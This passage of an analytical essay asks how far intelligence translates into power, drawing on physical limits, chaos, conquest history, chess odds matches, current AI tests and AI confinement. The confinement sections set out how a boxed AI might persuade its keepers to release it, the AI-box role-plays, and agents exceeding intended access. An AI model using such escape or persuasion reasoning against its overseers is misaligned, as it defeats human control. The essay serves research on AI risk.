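The formula has a fixed amount of waiting, but a better mind might need fewer experiments. If it could learn as much from two well-chosen experiments as from ten ordinary ones, the year of waiting would shrink to about ten weeks, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 50. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has replaced a lot of laboratory work with computation. But it first had to be trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades determining.

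A mind with enough equipment could also run many experiments at once, but that doesn't help when each one depends on the last. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one. Although the first is at least as large a speed-up as the second, the two views are consistent if every line of research has a minimum length. If the shortest possible chain of experiments takes two years, a thousand chains could run in parallel within a decade, but none could finish within a year.

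*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. This unevenness matters because an AI seeking power could choose its route. If inventing a new weapon involved two years of unavoidable waiting but stealing computing power involved only two weeks, we couldn't assume that people had two years to respond.

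### When the data doesn't exist

Experiments are slow to produce some data, but other data isn't available at all. Suppose that two theories, A and B, fit every observation so far equally well. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

where "odds" means the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If the two theories make the evidence equally probable, the odds stay the same, no matter who does the calculation. A superintelligence might notice that an old measurement favours one theory after all, or think of a cheaper test. But if the existing data really doesn't distinguish between the theories, more thought about that data won't either. Even in Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars, the author had to put the necessary information into the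 message.

An AI seeking power over humans would rarely be so short of data. It would mostly need to know how computers, markets and people behave, and people have recorded an enormous amount about all of them. Missing data is more likely to matter when the AI's keepers hide particular facts. No amount of intelligence would let the AI deduce a randomly chosen password from unrelated information, although it might persuade somebody to reveal the password.

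### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this fact to argue that some skills have a ceiling even for a mind of unlimited intelligence. Weather forecasts, the usual example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

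Even much more precise measurements extend a weather forecast only modestly. Suppose, as an illustration and not a model of the real atmosphere, that a forecast's error doubles every two days and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a certain size. Measuring a thousand times more precisely makes the initial error a thousand times smaller, but about ten doublings cancel that improvement (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the forecast stays useful for only about twenty days longer. In general, measuring F times more precisely adds 2 × log₂F days, so a millionfold improvement adds about forty days.

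Measurement also cannot improve indefinitely. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from removing the uncertainty at the atomic scale.

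AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with two other games. Almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. In chess, a superintelligence could play much better than the best humans. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine could outplay a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

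Much of the world is less predictable than some stories about superintelligence assume. In one story that AI Impacts describes, a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, which sets off a chain of events ending in factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument "ridiculous". The criticism is fair because the AI would have to predict a long series of human actions and accidents with no chance to correct its mistakes.

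Chaos may also limit manipulation. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says that the uncertainty then typically grows large in less than a second. An AI therefore probably couldn't find the perfect thing to say by exactly simulating the listener's brain. But fraudsters deceive people without such simulations, and AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable. Heninger and Johnson describe the effect of chaos on the behaviour of whole brains as at least partly an unsolved question. Chaos makes precise, long-term control of a person less plausible, but we can't infer from it how far ordinary persuasion could go.

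*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because if chaos made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and there is no good reason to assume they have. Some chaotic systems can also be controlled without being predicted. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

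A planner can often avoid the problem. A participant in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's article, suggests that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A casino, for example, doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it keeps an average of 2.7 per cent of the money bet.

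However, controlling a chaotic system usually requires regular observation and adjustment. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily as new uncertainties grew. A machine that could send only one message and never learn what happened next couldn't make such adjustments. Chaos therefore limits a machine with little feedback much more than one with a permanent internet connection.

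### Hard problems and useful approximations

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Ten cities have 181,440 possible routes, and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶. Some methods avoid checking every route, but for every known method that guarantees the exact answer, the work still grows very rapidly in the worst case. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more cities in the same time.

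Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, examines an argument that the writer Ramez Naam and others have based on facts like these. In a shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. Most of the tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in this sense.
2. So even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and these have small long-term effects.
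4. So highly intelligent AIs would have only small long-term effects.

The first premise is misleading because the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Few delivery companies would pay much for a shorter one. People can also change a problem to make it easier, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots know where they are. As for the second premise, the theory leaves out both differences in speed between machines and the amount of hardware an agent can obtain.

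Complexity theory is still informative. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that it is a sturdier foundation for thinking about AI than intuitions about intelligence. In *Complexity no bar to AI*, an online discussion of Gwern's essay, one participant argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially if one considers the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests.

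Hardness matters most where an approximate answer is worthless. An encryption key that is almost right doesn't decrypt anything. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. This assumes that the cipher has no shortcut, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in ordinary use. But an attacker might not need to break the cipher, so strong encryption can close one route to power while leaving others open. Gwern lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed at the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, including intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, tapping private cables and stealing keys.

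Gwern says the argument from hardness might be relevant to an AI permanently confined to one computer, but asks how intelligent such an AI could be "if it can't get out". This makes escape part of the definition of intelligence, which would make the claim that intelligence carries power trivially true. A confined AI could not respond to a hard problem by acquiring more computers, so hardness would limit it more than most other AIs.

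### An advantage over whom?

The limits of physics, chaos and complexity also apply to humans. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb. These limits help people only if they keep a machine's abilities close to human ones.

Even a modest advantage can become decisive if it accumulates. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that in 2016 the program Komodo would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. An investor who slightly beats the market every year can also become very rich, but only if allowed to keep the profits.

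Rivals are a different kind of limit because they react. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that once people find a profitable pattern and trade on it, the pattern tends to disappear. An AI's advantage in such a market would shrink as others responded, and faster if they had good AI too.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that humans with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence over long periods, because detailed prediction matters less for long-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks their conclusion is unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic conditions and the Swedish data might reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other qualities that leaders need,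 such as charisma.

Rivals of equal ability are a more serious problem for the carrying claim. Suppose one AI wants to cover the whole Earth with solar panels and an equally intelligent AI wants to cover it with forest. At most one can succeed, and making both more intelligent doesn't change this. The carrying claim therefore can't hold for every sufficiently intelligent AI in every situation, even if all of them have achievable goals and good access to the world.

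This doesn't mean that people would be safe. The strong inevitability thesis requires only one unfriendly AI that can achieve its goals, and two such AIs might agree to divide the Earth between them. In the comments on a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, one reader suggested that a society of AIs might have its own Interpol to stop dangerous members. Another asked where the human Interpol that protects squirrels was. Caplan thought hostile AIs were no scarier than existing hostile governments, and he doubted that AIs would advance rapidly. His comparison is reasonable if AIs remain about as capable as governments, but it offers little comfort to anyone who expects them to become much more capable.

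### Delay and prevention

Slow experiments and missing data mostly delay an AI, because it can wait for results or collect what it lacks. A delay can still prevent it from gaining power if people use the time. Suppose the quickest route to power takes an AI two years, mostly because of experiments it can't hurry. The AI fails if people need six months to notice the attempt and stop it, but succeeds if they need three years.

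The bottlenecks that slow down a machine's projects protect people only if people respond more quickly, and people are part of the slow outside world too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the same changes while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in The Lord of the Rings who needs a whole day to say hello.

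Chaos and computational hardness can permanently rule out some ways of gaining power. A machine can't carry out a plan that depends on predicting the weather a year ahead, and it may never be able to break a sound cipher. But these limits would keep it from gaining power only if it had no other way to do so. Rivals could prevent any one AI from dominating for as long as they remained comparable to it, but they would have to exist before it gained a decisive lead.

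Physical law is the firmest limit. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that a superintelligence is very unlikely to overturn the laws that physicists already know. Those laws allow nuclear weapons, factories and worldwide communication, so they don't stop a well-connected machine from becoming extremely powerful. But they imply that a machine, however intelligent, can't influence anything its signals and other physical effects never reach. To keep a superintelligence powerless this way, people would have to build surroundings that block those effects and still find a way to use the machine.

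## How closely does power follow intelligence in people, games and current AI systems?

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence trying to gain power, but there is evidence about smaller advantages in skill. Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their later careers. A few small armies have overthrown empires, chess engines have played grandmasters despite starting with fewer pieces, and AI systems now outperform people at some tasks that could bring power. In each case, it matters how much the more skilful side gained and what it had besides skill.

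### Test scores and careers

Strenze's sociology dissertation, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015), reprints a 2007 meta-analysis of studies on intelligence and success. It included only studies in which researchers tested people first and recorded their success later, so the success couldn't have caused the scores. In the studies that Strenze considers best, the average age was under 19 at the test and over 29 when researchers recorded education, occupation or income. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples on whether intelligent people become leaders and lead well.

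Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. A correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and income means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence (about 15 IQ points) are on average 0.23 standard deviations above average in income. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in income that goes along with variation in intelligence, here about 5 per cent. If the two quantities follow a joint bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will have the higher income with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

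| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| Leadership | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Income | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| Negotiation | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |

The first, second and fourth correlations come from Strenze's best studies. The one for negotiation comes from a smaller meta-analysis he cites, of 862 people. The leadership figure is corrected because people in the same workplace or group tend to differ less in intelligence than people in general, which makes correlations look smaller. Without that correction it is 0.21.

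Intelligence clearly helps people gain power, but it is far from guaranteeing it. The relationship is strongest for education, which is probably the least like power of the five outcomes. Income gives a person command over resources, and negotiation is a direct way to get something from somebody who wants something else, yet intelligence predicts both only weakly. Strenze also found that a combined measure of parents' social and economic status had a correlation of 0.18 with income, almost as high as that of intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and income was close to zero for people aged 20 to 24 but about 0.3 for people in their thirties.

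The figures don't show why intelligent people do better, but Strenze describes three possible explanations. Intelligent people may be better at solving the problems that stand between them and success. Prosperous families may raise children who do well both in tests and in life. Or colleges and employers may give places and jobs to people because they have high scores. Strenze concludes that the first two contribute, because intelligence still predicts success among people from similar backgrounds, and background still predicts success among people of similar intelligence. He found very little research on the third. If the third explanation matters, some of the success in the table is power that other people give to those who test well, and an AI would get it only if people treated AI systems the same way.

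### Would a wider gap matter more?

One objection is that differences in intelligence between humans are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a superintelligence. Height might hardly affect success at basketball if all the players were within a centimetre of each other, but it would matter a great deal if one were four metres tall.

We can put a number on this. Suppose intelligence varied u times as much as it does among humans, while each extra point brought the same extra income as before and everything else that affects income varied as much as it does now. A correlation of r would then become

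ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.23, making the variation in intelligence five times as wide raises it to 0.76, and making it ten times as wide raises it to 0.92. So a weak correlation among humans is compatible with intelligence mattering more than everything else when differences in intelligence are large enough.

This calculation assumes that each extra point brings the same benefit, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight colleagues rated each manager anonymously, and some of the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings for behaviour that people associate with good leaders rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

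In 1985, Simonton had proposed a reason for such a peak. A leader needs to be clever enough that rivals can't easily find fault with the leader's ideas, but not so clever that followers can't understand them. His theory puts the best level about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. For these managers that meant an IQ of about 124, and the difference between 124 and 120 was within sampling error.

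The evidence is fairly thin. Only 171 managers had complete data, and the ratings measured what colleagues thought of the managers rather than what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues stress this, and point out that among American presidents, estimated intelligence has a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance. The theory also assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. An AI that could explain its ideas at each listener's level might avoid the problem entirely.

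The relationship between ability and income may also level off near the top. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship becomes steeper near the top.

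Even if the Swedish result is right, it measures the average ability of people at each wage, which could level off at the top even if each extra point of ability still raised a person's expected wage. This could happen if luck and family connections put many people of ordinary ability into the best-paid jobs. So neither study shows that intelligence stops being useful at some point, and no study of humans could show what happens far beyond the human range.

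### Small forces that took large states

The careers in these studies took place in societies whose laws and habits mostly stayed the same. Conquest is closer to what people fear from AI. Kokotajlo's (2020) article for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three commanders who began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources. He says he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

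Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His target was the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, but he returned in 1521 and captured it. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace to get a meeting with the emperor, then ambushed him. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. By 1513 he had carried out the plan, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

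Better weapons were part of the explanation. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel armour, horses or gunpowder. But Afonso's enemies had guns too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, taught them to use it and gone home, and he seems right.

Local allies provided most of the soldiers. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors wanted to end Aztec rule. Afonso also depended on allies, whom he gained by taking sides in local conflicts, and Pizarro joined forces with some of the Inca generals. The commanders succeeded largely by gaining control of power that other people already had.

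The importance of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico and caused chaos, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic. However, Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires, and he had more support from home, so his success doesn't show that Cortés would have won without smallpox.

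Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The commanders knew when they could break a promise and which outrages people would tolerate. But he attributes this skill to experience. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for more than a century. There is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. This is plausible, but these cases can't show it.

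The same advantages did not always bring success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. They had Spanish weapons and knew what Cortés had done, but they found no rich empire with discontented subjects, and only four of them survived.

The three conquests are good evidence that an agent doesn't need more resources than everyone else to take over. They are much weaker evidence that a more capable agent will usually succeed, because the commanders could all meet their opponents, form alliances and fight in person.

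### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a cleaner comparison of skill with resources, because an engine can give its opponent a known advantage at the start. Players usually count a knight as worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Between grandmasters, an extra knight would normally decide the game.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on ideas from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its developers have made versions that specialise in playing with pieces missing. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, collected the results of one such version from 2024. Without its queen's knight, it scored 92 per cent in 1,123 fast games against online players with an average rating of 2389. A player rated 2818 with a full set of pieces would expect to score about the same against them.

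Later versions played stronger opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a 14-game match in which grandmaster Awonder Liang had an extra knight, and The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports a similar match against Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world. In the table, "3 + 2" means each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

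| Human player | Human's extra piece | Time limit | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 2 points out of 16 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | 3 + 2 | 2 points out of 10 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical (hours) | Ahead 4–3 with one game left |
| Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3 + 0 | 1 point out of 4 |
| Levy Rozman | Queen | 5 + 3 | 3 points out of 5 |

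Benjamin's score comes from a forum post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), and Rozman's comes from one quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Father, 2025). Ehlvest, once fifth in the world, thought he had lost mainly by moving too quickly.

These results show that a large enough advantage in skill can make up for a knight against one of the best players alive, and sometimes for a queen against a master. The developers have continued to increase the handicaps. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with an online blitz rating above 2500 who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. A second challenge, with Leela starting without either knight, followed in March 2026.

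But how many pieces an advantage in skill can make up for depends heavily on how long people have to think. Liang lost six of his ten games at 3 + 2 and won none, but he won one and drew three of the other four games in the match. Benjamin, rated about 200 points below Liang, scored at least as well as the engine over eight games at a classical time limit. The Leela Chess Zero project concluded that even strong players need more time to stay competitive.

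The reason is that an extra knight is enough to win if its owner makes no serious mistakes, however well the engine plays. Leela therefore depends on human error. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports games in which humans had an extra rook. Leela kept the positions chaotic until its opponents overlooked something. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. (The score measures how closely a player's moves match the quality of an engine's choices.)

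Small changes in the rate of error can make a large difference over a whole game. A player with a 2 per cent chance of a decisive mistake on each of 60 moves has about a 30 per cent chance of making none. If more thinking time reduces the risk to 0.5 per cent a move, that chance rises to about 74 per cent. People guarding an AI might likewise do better if they could make few decisions and take a long time over each.

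Chess could exaggerate the value of intelligence outside the game. The rules guarantee that Leela gets every other move, sees the whole board and has its moves take effect. The opponent can't bring in a colleague, add more pieces or switch the engine off. Leela has also practised this exact task a great deal. Kolby Mcgowan, who helps to train the odds versions, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the training now uses more than 400,000 games in which one side plays a piece down against a network that imitates human play. Leela can learn from these games which traps people fall into. An AI trying to take over the world couldn't rehearse hundreds of thousands of times in the real world, though it might learn a lot about people from ordinary contact with them.

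Chess could also understate the value of intelligence. Leela can't acquire extra pieces, win over its opponent's pieces or discover a new kind of move. Cortés gained most of his army after he landed. A real-world agent that starts with few resources might also gain more along the way, in which case its initial disadvantage would be a poor predictor of the outcome.

### What current AI systems achieve

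Current AI systems are the most direct evidence, because some already exceed human experts at tasks on Bostrom's list of superpowers, including persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result contrasts sharply with the near-zero correlation between intelligence and negotiation in humans. An AI doesn't need to resemble a very intelligent person, so it can be much better at influencing people than we would expect from human test scores. A canvasser's skill is also a fairly literal form of power, since it raises money. But the donors chose whether to give, and persuading someone to support a charity is easier than persuading a guard to break a rule and risk being fired. The result makes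 it more plausible that an AI could recruit people, but doesn't show how much the AI could get them to do.

Computer attacks are another route to power. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress was running ahead of its earlier trend. The simulated network had no staff to detect and respond to intruders, so the model faced no active opponent. Still, control of a poorly defended network is real power, and gaining it doesn't require any human's agreement.

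Trials in which an AI runs a business test what happens when people provide the resources from the start. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a version of Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could search for suppliers, set prices and talk to customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money over about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away its stock.

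Those models are now well out of date, so the trials aren't evidence that today's systems would fail. The trials are still useful because they reverse the usual picture of a confined superintelligence. The shopkeeper had money, a market and people to carry out its instructions, but it lacked the judgement to keep what it had. The same kind of system could write good software and explain difficult science, but those skills didn't bring the practical sense that the job required, and customers who were less knowledgeable in most respects got the better of it.

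In software development, a large improvement in one skill can lead to a much smaller improvement in final output. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

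If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, the bottleneck formula in the previous section implies that about 64 per cent of the original work lay outside the part that AI accelerated. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the rate of releases by only 56 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, and 180 per cent was the largest effect, not the average. Future systems may also take over testing, design and other work that people still do. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which better programming can't do much to change. If every developer has similar tools, each one also faces more competition for the same users.

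### Where skill became control

The biggest gains came where the more skilful side could use what other people already had. Cortés acquired an army, successful canvassers obtain other people's money, and a network attacker takes over machines that somebody else bought. In ordinary careers, colleges and employers decide what an intelligent person receives, and the rewards for intelligence are modest. The software developers in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study could produce far more code, but they couldn't make anyone install it.

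The other side's opportunity to respond also matters. Leela does best when its opponent has to move quickly, and the simulated network didn't respond to the attack at all. Pizarro's ambush worked because the Inca emperor didn't expect one. With more time or better warning, weaker players can often use an advantage in resources that they would otherwise lose, so the same gap in skill can lead to opposite results under different conditions. They may still lose, as Liang usually did with an extra knight, although he did better in some of the games.

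The evidence counts against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent automatically gets what it wants, at least for the gaps in skill observed so far. It better fits the weaker claim in Danaher's doomsday argument. An agent with a large advantage in strategy, persuasion or hacking is likely to gain power if it can reach people or machines that already have power and nobody responds in time. The human correlations offer little reassurance because they cover a narrow range of intelligence, and the AI results suggest that machines can exceed people at influencing others without first exceeding them at everything else.

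But in all these cases the more skilful side started with some access. Cortés could speak to the Aztecs' enemies through interpreters, Leela had its turn to move, and the AI systems had listeners, customers or a network connection. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond the access their developers had meant to give them, so it is especially important to know how well people can restrict AI systems' access.

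## Can a superintelligent AI be confined?

Confining an AI means keeping it where it can have little or no effect on the outside world. A confined superintelligence might keep all its skill but have almost nothing to use it on, which is what defenders of the containment thesis hope for. Yet Chalmers, whose phrase "leakproof singularity" is the source of the thesis's other name, concluded that nobody could fully achieve such a singularity.

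### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers warns that an AI with a body might compete with people for space and energy and could harm them directly. He therefore suggests that developers first create AI and AI+ in a simulated world inside a computer, where the AI could do as it liked without acting directly on anything outside. AI+ systems might even design AI++ within the simulation while people watched and decided whether the results were safe to release. The laws of the simulated world would have to make it impossible to leave from within, so it could contain nothing like the red pill in *The Matrix*, which gets people out of a simulation.

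But people would gain nothing from the AI unless they at least observed it, and once they do, information from the virtual world reaches them and can affect their actions. Chalmers concludes that a perfectly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. Fox (2024) adds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that an AI that knows nothing about the real world can't help with real-world problems.

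Observing a confined AI is risky because it could influence the people able to release it. Chalmers presumes that the creators will have some means of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection or a robot body, since many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on that access. The AI could try to persuade them, for instance by describing the diseases it would cure and the people who would die in the coming months if it stayed confined. An AI++ could work out from human psychology which messages would succeed. It might not even need to send messages, because if it had read human texts, it could predict how its observers would react and behave in whatever way would make them want to release it.

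So the keepers must also stop information from leaking in. Chalmers says they shouldn't talk to the AI or let it learn about people. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave, adds that the simulated AIs must not be able to tell how the observers react. Without seeing reactions, an AI can't tell whether its attempts to influence the observers are working. Even then, Chalmers thinks some information would get in, because people would have designed the virtual world and its quirks would be clues to their existence. An AI++ might notice clues that they had missed. It might also prepare an escape just in case the world had designers.

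Developers would find the rule about information very hard to follow today. They train the leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems know a great deal about people before anyone tries to confine them. To follow the rule, developers would have to give up the training method that made the systems so capable.

Chalmers says of AI++ that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He is more hopeful about AI and early AI+. If people leave these systems no easy exits and don't communicate with them, he thinks people could at first observe them without handing over control. If the systems had undesirable properties, people could keep them isolated or slow the simulation down. If they seemed helpful, people could allow limited communication first and wider access later.

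This method would require a huge amount of computing power to simulate a whole physical world in detail, and the AI inside could think only as fast as the computer allowed. Designers could save computation by giving the world simple physics and running the AI's mind as a separate process. The AI would then find no brain in its own body, and Chalmers expects it would probably come to believe that mind and body are separate. He sees some benefit in the limit on speed, because it would also slow an intelligence explosion.

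The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece on the IEET website, objects that people could simply unplug the machines. They could if they noticed the danger in time and whoever was in charge of the plug still wanted to pull it. Chalmers worries that an AI++ would change that person's mind, so the objection doesn't answer him. Chalmers also has a moral worry about unplugging, because he thinks ending a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide.

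### Would an AI++ that wants to leave always manage it?

Chalmers's argument about AI++ can be set out as follows:

1. A confined AI++ is of no use unless it affects the people who observe it.
2. Some way of behaving would lead those people to release it.
3. An AI++ could find that way of behaving.
4. So a useful AI++ that wants to leave will leave.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Chalmers supports mostly with examples of tempting offers. Whether the premise is true depends on the observers and the exit as well as on the AI's intelligence. If the observers have no means of opening the exit, persuading them isn't enough. If they see only ten yes-or-no answers, the AI can choose from just 1,024 sets of answers, and perhaps none of them would persuade anyone to do anything dangerous.

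The premise also assumes part of the carrying claim, because it implies that any AI++ that people observe can achieve one particular goal, getting out. Citing Chalmers's conclusion as evidence that intelligence brings power is therefore circular. Without the premise, his argument supports only the claim that nobody could be sure an AI++ would stay confined. The argument from unforeseen options fell short in the same way.

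Chalmers's advice about early AI+ doesn't have this weakness. It requires only that confinement is likely to work for a while and that people learn something useful in the meantime.

### The AI-box role-plays

Some evidence about premise 2 comes from a game. In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought they could safely keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer and talk to it by text. He offered to play the AI while a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. He played against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in.

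He later wrote detailed rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to allow it, so tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't win. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more.

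Fox reports that gatekeepers released Yudkowsky in three of five trials. *AI-box experiment* quotes his account of the last three, which he played for money, winning one and losing two. He must therefore have won the first two, in 2002. Justin Corwin ran another 26 trials, and *AI boxing containment* reports that gatekeepers released Yudkowsky and Corwin in many trials but not all.

These results are surprising because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. If a human can sometimes change such a person's mind in an evening, it would be rash to assume a superintelligence couldn't.

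But the trials are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in. The five gatekeepers weren't a random sample, since they chose to take part and Yudkowsky chose whom to accept. Even if they had been, three releases in five trials would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for the true rate. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy makes the experiments even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts private because he thinks people who read a successful argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether a real AI could use the winning argument. For example, a gatekeeper might have released Yudkowsky because a reported escape would teach the public a useful lesson about AI risk, which would not be a reason to release a superintelligence.

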